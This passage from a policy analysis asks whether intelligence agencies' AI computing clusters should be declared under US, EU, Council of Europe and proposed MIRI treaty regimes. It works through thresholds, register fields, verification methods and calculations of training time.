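| 16-bit | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 101,000 | 131 MW |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 51,000 | 66 MW |
| 8-bit, with credit for sparsity | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 | 33 MW |

The Utah site could power at most about 50,000 H100s, so on the middle line it would have missed the threshold by about 1 percent. Newer chips would put it well over. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips does about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations a second without sparsity. About 280 of these racks would reach the threshold, drawing about 33 megawatts.

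The order required the Commerce Secretary to consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, when setting and updating the thresholds. This gave the intelligence agencies a way to protect themselves that was less conspicuous than an exemption, since raising a threshold slightly can remove a site from a register.

### The rule Commerce never finished

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, and excluded sparsity from the count. The reporting duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", defined to include any entity "organized under the laws of the United States". A lawyer could perhaps read that phrase broadly enough to cover the NSA, but the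 bureau expected the thresholds to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. An intelligence agency would have good reason to refuse that schedule in a treaty, because it would give foreign governments advance notice of new machines. The required questions covered only AI models and general security risks, so companies would have had to report details such as a cluster's location only if the bureau asked for them.

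The rule would have sent the information only to American officials, so the secrecy argument hardly applied. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. But companies were to send their notifications to an ordinary email address, and the proposal described no separate channel for classified clusters, though a contractor with an NSA machine would have needed one.

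Commerce also cited signals intelligence as a reason to require reporting. It noted that makers of signals-intelligence equipment use AI to capture signals better and remove noise, and argued that the government needed to know whether American industry could supply the necessary models. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* (2024) quotes an official statement that presented the rule as a way to "bolster our national defense".

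In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the proposed rule's use of computing thresholds. The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

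### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no register of computing clusters. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use and adds duties for companies that sell large general-purpose models. Its national-security exclusion is still important because treaty negotiators might copy the wording.

The exclusion, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not affect the member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body is involved. A contractor working only for an intelligence agency therefore gets the same protection as the agency, unlike a contractor under the American order. A 2026 regulation has since amended the provision, according to *Article 2*, an online copy of the amended text.

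The exclusion depends on use, so the same speech-transcription program can be exempt at an intelligence agency and regulated at a police station. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces the end of the official explanation, under which a civilian or police system falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. This rule is workable for software but would be awkward for a cluster, because the operator can switch from searching intercepts to training a commercial model in an afternoon. Treaty partners would most need to check what the cluster is used for, but they would have to take the operator's word for it.

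*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU's AI Act, gives the legislators' reasons for the exemption. It justifies the military part by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and by the special character of defense policy, which is subject to public international law. It justifies the national-security part by the same article and by the nature and "operational needs" of the work. Those needs could include secrecy. This is the closest the Act comes to the secrecy argument, and it doesn't explain what an adversary would learn or do.

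Critics attacked both the vagueness of the exclusion and its legal basis. ECNL (2022), a civil-society organization, found that an earlier draft, which excluded only military uses, did not define "military purposes", and neither did the treaty provisions cited in the draft. The final Act extended the exclusion to national security, which it also left undefined.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's national-security exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. It also predicts that officials will struggle to separate national security, which is excluded, from public security, which is not. One relevant ruling, made by the EU's Court of Justice in 2020, directly concerned signals intelligence. In a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the court held that EU law covered British rules requiring telecommunications companies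 to give bulk data to the intelligence agencies, even though the rules' purpose was national security. By the same logic, the EU could regulate a company that hosts an agency's computers even if it couldn't regulate the agency.

The Act also uses restricted disclosure as an alternative to exemption. As adopted, it requires certain high-risk AI systems to be registered in an EU database, but puts those used for policing, migration and border control in a secure section closed to the public. Police forces also have informants and methods to protect, and legislators judged that restricting access to the entries was enough. Intelligence agencies have a stronger objection to registration if rival governments can read the entries.

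### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defense entirely. It also does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions.

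The Council's founding statute excludes national defense from its work, which explains the convention's defense clause but not its national-security clause. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organization, has ruled on intelligence agencies many times. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled that GCHQ's bulk interception program had violated the right to privacy. The governments chose to leave national security out of the AI convention when they could have included it. Secrecy may have been one of their motives, but a wish to avoid outside scrutiny would have produced the same clause.

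A state that uses the exemption doesn't have to notify anyone, so other parties may not know which activities it covers. This makes the human rights condition hard to enforce through the convention.

### What the EU asks of data centers

The EU's most detailed register of computing sites exists for energy policy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Each year, operators must report the owner's name, municipality, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use, among other details. The register includes every measurement that the NSA published for Utah in 2009 or tried to withhold in Bluffdale, but not the number of AI chips or the speed of the network between them.

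It also includes two figures that would be more revealing than any of these, total storage capacity and the amount of data that arrived during the year. If a center can hold *C* exabytes and receives *T* exabytes a year, it can keep everything it receives for about

*C* ÷ *T* years.

A center with 10 exabytes of storage and 5 exabytes of yearly traffic would fill up in two years unless it deleted or compressed data. A foreign government that knew both figures for an interception center could estimate how long its own messages might be kept there. Retention time is one of the more damaging facts a register could reveal, and an AI agreement can work without it.

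The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The Commission can read every entry and each member state can read those for its own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The reason given in the regulation is commercial interests. Averages for a type or size of data center are published only when the group has at least three sites. This rule would help conceal a country's only intelligence cluster only if the country also had comparable civilian sites. The largest published size category is "more than 10 megawatts", so the categories would not help anyone find a large AI cluster.

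csoconnect's *Data centres are becoming Europe's most-disclosed infrastructure* reported that the EU expected to adopt a sustainability rating label for data centers in June 2026. If large civilian sites carry public labels, a large building without one could attract attention.

### Does an intelligence center count as defense?

Article 12(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), the energy law behind the EU's data-center reporting rules, exempts data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of," defense and civil protection. It does not mention intelligence or national security.

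Civil protection usually means disaster response, so an intelligence center would have to qualify as defense. Some would qualify easily, such as a center run by France's foreign intelligence service, which belongs to the armed forces ministry, or one that intercepts military radio. But Germany's foreign intelligence service reports to the Chancellery, and a German center that monitored sanctions evasion or drug smuggling would fit the wording poorly, though its secrets could be just as sensitive.

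It is also unclear how far the word "exclusively" reaches. In the English text it seems to apply to centers that provide services for defense, but not to centers "used for" defense. On that reading, an agency's own center could qualify even if it also did other work, while a company's center would have to provide services only for defense. A stricter reader would require exclusive use in both cases, since otherwise one military server might exempt a commercial building.

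An agency outside the exemption could still rely on Article 4(2) of the EU treaty, although the Privacy International ruling makes that argument less certain when a private company runs the site. It could also claim confidentiality, since operators don't have to publish information protected by laws on trade secrets and confidentiality. EUDCA, the data-center industry's association, advises that member states may expand what counts as a trade secret, and that they may also bring more centers into the scheme than the EU requires.

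An agency that rents space in a commercial data center may need no exemption. The owner reports one set of figures for the whole building and may collect its customers' figures through an anonymous internal system. The agency's machines add a little to a total that nobody connects with the agency. This hides a small cluster quite well, but if a treaty used the same method, a large one could also go unnoticed.

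### Who decides, and by what test

| Rule | Who decides what is exempt | Test | Must anyone report that the exempt site exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | No exemption to decide, though Commerce set the thresholds | Apparently owner, since agencies seem to be outside the duty | Not for an agency's own cluster, but a contractor's would be reported |
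| EU AI Act | The user or its government at first, with possible review by courts | Exclusive purpose | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state | Purpose | No |
| EU data-center reporting | The operator and its government in practice | Purpose or use | No |

None of the exemptions in the table requires a government to show that disclosure would cause harm. Like the American exclusion from nuclear inspections, they apply to any activity in a protected category. Utah's records law had a harm test, and Bluffdale lost under that test when it argued the NSA's case. A harm test would fit the secrecy argument better, but an agency would have to explain its secrets to someone, and a treaty would have to specify whom.

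The EU has only the powers its members have given it, so its laws cannot extend to national security. That limit would not apply to sovereign states signing an AI treaty. The 27 member governments do not let the EU regulate their intelligence agencies, but as independent states they could still agree to declare those agencies' computing clusters. They have accepted a similar burden under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose challenge inspections can reach intelligence sites.

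An official who favored an exemption could point out, more practically, that governments keep insisting on national-security clauses even in agreements that demand little of them. This is good evidence of what negotiators will ask for, but weak evidence that a declaration would be harmful, because no government had to specify the harm to get the clause.

### Chip exports in 2026

In 2026 the US government considered using export controls to obtain information and guarantees about foreign computing. A draft rule would have covered exports of more than 200,000 advanced AI chips. The US considered requiring the buyer's government to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026), which relied on documents seen by Reuters. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in March and was working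 on other export rules.

A licensing system like the one in the draft would give Washington some of the information that a cluster register would. If the chips were H100s, 200,000 of them would draw about 260 megawatts, four times the planned maximum of the Utah site. A foreign intelligence agency that needed a license for such an order would reveal its size to the American government before the chips arrived, whatever exemption its own country had negotiated. The NSA buys most of its chips from American companies and has no comparable need to disclose its orders to a foreign licensing office. An intelligence exemption would therefore hide more about American clusters than about those of countries that depend on American chips.

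## A proposed AI agreement that would register intelligence clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs and tracks the chips that could carry them out. The draft has no national-security exemption, so intelligence agencies would declare their clusters like everyone else, though inspectors could check those sites less intrusively.

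The team calls most of its numbers best guesses and admits that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the point about political will in a shorter version for a conference's proceedings in July. But the draft agreement lists what a register would contain, so readers can test the secrecy argument against each entry.

### What states would declare

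Article V applies to any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity that share a building, work together on one job, or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a 16-chip cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The threshold in the 2023 American order was about 6,000 times higher, so an agency whose clusters fell well below that threshold would still have to declare a few racks used for transcribing telephone calls.

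Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the AI chips in every covered cluster, listing their location, type, quantity, interconnects (the links between chips) and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

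The draft is less clear about a codebreaking hall without AI chips. The 47,000 ordinary servers in the 2019 estimate for attacking a 1,024-bit prime could do about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about 140 H100-equivalents, or about nine times Article V's threshold. Under the team's notes, the agreement would cover any chips above the threshold that "could be configured for training or running AIs", which probably includes those servers. But the register requires details only of AI chips, so an agency could declare the hall without listing anything inside it. The agreement would not cover special-purpose chips that can only test keys.

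States would send their cluster declarations to a Coalition Technical Body, which would have to pass them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. China would therefore receive the NSA's entries in full, and the United States would receive those of Chinese agencies. Britain and France would have no equivalent right to see these entries.

A parallel treaty text on the website of the 2025 MIRI book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the central role to an international agency called the ISIA. Codebreakers would probably prefer an agency that could keep the register entries to itself, but Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to insist on checking each other with their own analysts, which seems realistic.

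### The register, field by field

| Entry | What it would tell an adversary about a codebreaking center | What the agreement would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Almost nothing about a large site with its own substation, but it would expose a few racks in a rented building | Inspectors could not visit, and partners could not match the entry to a building seen by satellite |
| Type of chip | Whether the hall can do AI work, and roughly when the agency bought the chips | Partners could not convert a count into computing capacity |
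| Quantity | The speed of a key search, which matters for only a few key lengths | Partners could not work out how fast the site could train a banned model |
| Serial numbers | Which shipments, suppliers and perhaps cover companies the agency used | A state could show inspectors the same chips at two sites |
| Interconnects | Whether the machines suit the linear algebra in the Diffie–Hellman attack | Partners could not tell a training cluster from a room of separate machines |
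| Updates every 90 days | When the agency expands, to within three months | Partners would learn of new chips later |
| 14 days' notice of transfers | When new machines will arrive, before they do | Chips could disappear between one site and the next |

A cluster's exact location is harder to keep secret under this draft than under an agreement that only required declarations. Declaring a region instead of an address would protect a small cluster, but the draft calls for continuous checks at the site and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Inspectors would need the address to do this.

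Overseas listening posts raise a further problem, because each state must declare the clusters "within their jurisdiction". A cluster at an American post abroad would seem to belong on the host country's register. The entry could reveal which government had agreed to host the post.

A rival with a supplier's sales records could use serial numbers to trace a batch of chips to the company that bought it, then look for other purchases by the same company. An agency that buys through intermediaries would lose that cover, though the serial numbers would reveal nothing about ciphers.

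States could avoid most of this by registering sealed codes. For each chip, the host would combine the serial number with a secret random number, run the result through a standard one-way function, and register only the output. Inspectors would later choose some chips, and the host would reveal their serial and random numbers. If running those numbers through the function gave the registered code, the chip would match the entry. Without the random number, a rival could try all the likely serial numbers, since these follow patterns. One weakness is that a host could register the same chip under two codes at two sites, so inspectors would have to visit both on the same day.

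For interconnects, a yes-or-no answer would usually be enough. The draft's definition of a networked cluster already uses a threshold of 25 gigabits a second, and an intelligence cluster's entry could record only whether its interconnect was above or below a similar threshold. The entry would no longer describe the network, though it would still give some indication of the cluster's purpose.

The notice of transfers is the most damaging entry in the table. A declaration normally describes machines that are already in place, but this one would give a rival two weeks to prepare for a delivery. Signals-intelligence agencies know that equipment can be tampered with in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting shipments of network hardware to install surveillance tools. The Technical Body would also have to approve each transfer, and the United States and China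 could each veto its decisions. On a plain reading, China could stop the NSA from moving its own chips, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese agency. An agency could reasonably refuse those terms on grounds other than secrecy.

The 90-day updates would be easier to give up. At the rate the team assumes, an H100 does about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so 130 of them could complete a banned training run between two updates. With yearly updates, 32 chips could do it. Neither interval is short enough to catch a violation without other monitoring, so partners would lose little by letting intelligence clusters report once a year, provided there was another way to monitor how the chips were used.

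### A banned model in under six hours

The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The team assumes that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they achieve half of their theoretical speed. At 50,000 H100s, the most that the Utah site's planned power could support, the rate would be

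50,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The site would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours.

It could match DeepSeek-R1's total in less than a day. It could reach 10²² operations in about three and a half minutes, and the draft allows runs above that size only with approval and monitoring.

The 5.6-hour figure is a minimum, because splitting a modest training job across 50,000 chips wastes much of their capacity, and developers usually need many trial runs before the one they keep. But even if waste tripled the time, the job would finish in about 17 hours. A 5.6-hour run takes up less than 0.1 percent of a year, so it would not show up in annual figures for electricity or water use.

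The calculation is a strong argument against leaving such a site off the register. Partners would have no declared count for judging the site's capabilities, no right to install instruments there, and only the host's word that it was used for codebreaking. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have an obvious place to do it. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government AI facilities exist today, but they think this may change as governments see what superintelligence could do for them. An exemption for intelligence sites would give those governments a legal way to build one.

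The MIRI draft's inspection rules would make an exemption for intelligence clusters worse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. If intelligence clusters were also exempt from the register, China would have no formal way to check the NSA's clusters, and the United States would have no formal way to check those of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

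How dangerous an exempt site would be depends on whether the team is right that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could end human life. Someone who accepts even the 10 percent chance of extinction that the team discusses would struggle to name a codebreaking secret worth that risk. The same site would seem a minor breach to someone who regards models trained with 10²⁴ operations as ordinary commercial products, which many were in 2025. Intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of which view is right.

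### Which clusters rivals could find anyway

The secrecy argument fails at its third step if rivals can find an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard this would be for clusters of different sizes. The table lists their estimates, the power each cluster would need at 1.3 kilowatts per H100, and how long the cluster would take to reach the banned level.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Could foreign intelligence find it? | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
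|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Easily | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 130 kW | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | 21 kW | Very hard | 2 years |

The team based these estimates on judgment rather than trials, although the Utah case supports the top of the table. Satellites are useful mainly for clusters above about 10,000 chips, which need large buildings, substations and cooling. For smaller clusters, the team relies more on sales records, informants and smuggling investigations. It expects that even classified government programs bought their chips through traceable channels.

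Registering the largest clusters would reveal little about their location and would ensure that sites able to break the rules within hours are checked. A 16-chip cluster would need two years to break the rules. An agency might reasonably ask for a higher threshold for its smallest clusters, perhaps 100 chips, because rivals would otherwise learn about rooms they could never have found. But a higher threshold would risk letting a state set up dozens of unregistered rooms and connect them.

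The hard cases are clusters of about 100 to 10,000 chips, where the arguments for secrecy and for registration are both strongest. Rivals may not know about these clusters, so declaring them could reveal a secret, but they are large enough to train a banned model in days or weeks.

An exemption might not even keep the total secret. Under Article VI, the coalition would track every new AI chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster. If intelligence chips dropped out of that system, a rival could estimate how many there were by subtraction:

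exempt chips ≈ chips made or imported − declared chips − chips destroyed or in small unregistered sets.

The estimate would include chips held by any other exempt body, such as the armed forces, and older chips would make it less exact. Smuggling would distort it far more for some countries than others. The team thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so an American estimate of China's exempt chips could be off by several times the capacity of the Utah site. A Chinese estimate of the American total would be more accurate because it would be based on more reliable records. To hide the numbers, an exemption would have to cover the factories' records as well, which would leave a gap in the part of the agreement meant to catch smugglers.

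### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Article VII would require continuous verification of how the chips in declared clusters are used. Paragraph 5 would let the Technical Body vary the method according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around those who enter. The notes say that intelligence agencies and militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers and may use them for purposes that "have nothing to do with AI". Paragraph 5 changes only the method of verification, so these sites would still appear on the register.

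The draft doesn't lower the standard of proof for intelligence clusters either. If the Technical Body can't get enough assurance from the methods available, the chips must be switched off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. An agency would therefore need a method that reveals less but still convinces its partners.

Few of the methods in Article VII would suit a codebreaking center. Declaring each job and letting the coalition rerun it would reveal the work itself. Cameras and resident inspectors would reveal nearly as much. Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside the racks would reveal less, but it would still show when the machines were busy, a more detailed version of the information the NSA tried to hide in Bluffdale. The draft also allows hardware that could disable chips remotely. The Executive Council would have to approve its use, but an agency would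 still worry that a hostile government might find a way to trigger it alone.

The restrictions in Article VII's fourth paragraph look more promising. One would slow the connections between chips, because training in 2025 needed much faster links than running a finished model did. Slower links would suit a key search but not the linear algebra for a 1,024-bit prime.

For that work, the coalition could instead restrict the kind of arithmetic the chips do. An H100 is nearly 60 times slower on 64-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones. If someone could lock 50,000 of them to 64-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take two weeks instead of 5.6 hours. That would give automated monitoring more time to detect a violation, but would not prevent it. The codebreakers would also need the chips' integer circuits left on, and those can do AI calculations too, though slowly.

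Both sides would have to trust a lock of this kind, and the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that chip mechanisms able to resist a capable government afraid of being caught would take two to five years to develop, and less secure versions a matter of months. The draft would have every state declare and consolidate its clusters within 120 days. Until the mechanisms were ready, the agencies that most needed automated checks would have to either admit inspectors or leave their machines idle.

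Mauricio Baker, who wrote the study of nuclear verification, and four colleagues also tried to reconcile verification with confidentiality in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of checks on data centers with thousands of advanced chips. One layer is built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. With this redundancy, an agency could in principle refuse the most intrusive layer and accept others. But Baker and his colleagues caution that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

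Ben Harack and colleagues, including Scher, are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in hardware. That is encouraging for ordinary data centers, but a codebreaking center is harder to verify than most because its owner would be hiding the purpose of the computation as well as the data.

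### Keeping AI chips out of secret buildings

Keeping AI chips out of secret buildings is the simplest way to keep foreign inspectors out of them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Lisa Thiergart advised governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities. Under a related rule in the 2025 draft, states should try not to house AI chips with unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues add that this isn't strictly necessary, since most data centers mix the two and changing that could cost more than it saved.

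A signals-intelligence agency that followed the advice would use two buildings. One would hold the AI chips that transcribe, translate and sort intercepts, and the agency would declare it and allow some form of monitoring. The other would hold storage and special-purpose codebreaking chips. Inspectors might still want to confirm that the second building had no AI chips, but that would be easier than working out what a hall full of AI chips was doing. Checking a few racks chosen at random would help considerably, because a single H100 would prove a violation.

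The separation has drawbacks. Intercepts would have to travel between the buildings over protected links, which adds to what the agency must guard. The register would also show how many AI chips the agency had, which the Utah construction papers did not. And separation doesn't help when the codebreakers use AI chips, for example to guess passwords. Those machines would have to go in the declared building or be replaced by special-purpose ones.

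Separating AI clusters from codebreaking machines is much cheaper before construction than afterward. American agencies are seeking $9 billion partly because their existing buildings can't run the newest AI chips, so they will need new halls whatever happens to the treaty. Planning those halls apart from the codebreaking sites would keep open the option of declaring them, at little extra cost. The small clusters at listening posts face a different problem, because the draft would have states move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored facilities. A post that filters signals on the spot would lose more from that move than from registering its cluster.

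### The case for an exemption

The agencies' strongest complaint about the draft concerns training data. Before any training run could exceed 10²² operations, the state would have to give the Technical Body supervised access to all the training data, and then American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. If the NSA trained a speech model on intercepted calls in a rare dialect, sixteen H100s would cross that threshold in about a week. To continue, the agency would have to show the data to an international body, and perhaps to Chinese inspectors. The draft would limit copying and require a log of everyone who viewed the data, but viewing it would be enough to reveal whose calls the agency had recorded.

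The agency could avoid this by keeping its runs small or by adapting a model that someone else had trained. It could also ask for a carveout, since the draft lets the Technical Body authorize activities it considers safe. An exception for the data alone, with inspectors checking only the size of the run and the method, would address this complaint better than exempting the whole cluster. Partners would need a reliable way to measure the size of a run without seeing its data.

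Some critics doubt that counting chips and capping operations would control AI well enough to justify any such intrusion. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that limits based on the number of operations are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computing and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. If so, the register would have little benefit, and even modest harm to intelligence work could outweigh it.

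The draft itself contains evidence for this view. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would need about

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²,

barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The team's answer is to ban research that would make training more efficient. The value of the register therefore depends on a research ban that would be much harder to enforce than a chip count. If the ban failed, the declared agencies would have given up their secrets for a limit that stopped less every year.

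Improving methods also weaken the case for leaving large sites out, because a hall of 50,000 chips could use them to train a more dangerous model in the same 5.6 hours, or an equally dangerous one in much less time. Hooker's objection is a better argument against relying on the register alone than for exempting the largest clusters.

An exempt cluster could also be dangerous without training anything. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, but warned that verification would become harder as models improved. Models have improved considerably since then. If a model can do AI research, a large secret cluster that only runs it may matter nearly as much as one that trains a new model, and a cap on training would not cover it.

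### Agencies as verifiers

Intelligence agencies would have to declare their own clusters and would also be responsible for finding undeclared clusters in other countries. Under the draft agreement, states would verify compliance through national technical means, a treaty term for their own surveillance, which the draft defines to include signals and cyber capabilities. The NSA, for example, would have its own data centers on the list of declared clusters and would intercept foreign communications to look for data centers missing from it.

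The register would benefit the agencies that declare their clusters. An analyst who suspects that a building in another country is an AI cluster could check the register, and a large building that was not listed would deserve attention. The register would help most with clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips, which the agencies would have the most trouble finding on their own. If foreign intelligence agencies were exempt, any unexplained data hall could be a violation or a lawful intelligence site, and analysts often could not tell which.

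The double role also creates a conflict of interest. The same agency would advise its government on whether a rival's declaration is complete and on how much harm its own declaration might do. It has a reason to exaggerate that harm, and no outsider could correct it. It might also be reluctant to use what it finds. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster and the only evidence was a decrypted message, Beijing would learn that its cipher was broken. This kind of disclosure did the damage in 1927, and it could happen whether or not the NSA's clusters were registered.

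Declared sites would also attract more surveillance. The draft forbids states to interfere with each other's national technical means or to deliberately conceal things in ways that impede them. Codebreaking centers shield their rooms and encrypt their links to keep foreign agencies out, and the same precautions would hide AI work. The draft doesn't settle whether repairing a server that a rival had hacked would count as interference. No signals-intelligence agency could accept a rule that treated such a repair as interference, so a real treaty would have to distinguish normal security from concealment.

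The register could also help an attacker. As a last resort, Article XII would allow cyber operations and military strikes against sites that were building superintelligence, and the team notes that consolidated chips are easier to disable. Registering a large site would add little to what satellites show, but registering a small one would give an agency's most capable rivals the location of a target.

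Protecting whistleblowers would also be difficult. The draft would protect officials and contractors who reported concealed chips or undeclared data centers, including from prosecution. But section 798 of title 18 could still make an NSA engineer's report a crime unless Congress amended the law or defined the Technical Body as an authorized recipient. If intelligence clusters were exempt, anyone who reported that one existed would have no protection under the draft, because the cluster would not be a violation. Partners would then lose one of the few methods that the team rates as useful for clusters of every size.

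### Open and closed states

The United States has already published much of the information that a register would require about its largest sites. China discloses far less about its intelligence agencies. If both exempted their clusters, Beijing could still consult the American public record, while Washington would have to rely on satellites, spies and intercepts. In terms of information alone, a mutual declaration should therefore favor the United States.

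But a declaration is only useful if it is honest, and a false one is harder to hide in an open country. If the NSA left a large cluster off the list, a budget document, a bid protest or a disaffected employee might expose it. A Chinese agency would run less of that risk. An American official could fairly object that the United States would end up with a complete register and China with a selective one. That is a good reason to demand thorough checks, particularly on clusters too small for satellites to find, but not to accept a mutual exemption, which would let the less open state legally hide all its intelligence clusters.

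The draft describes a possible smaller first step, in which each country would confidentially tell the other once a year about its most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers that run them. Intelligence clusters might not come up at that stage, since the disclosures would concern particular AI systems.

In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Scher and colleagues recommend as preparation for an agreement. The public accounts do not appear to mention any declaration of computing clusters, civilian or secret.
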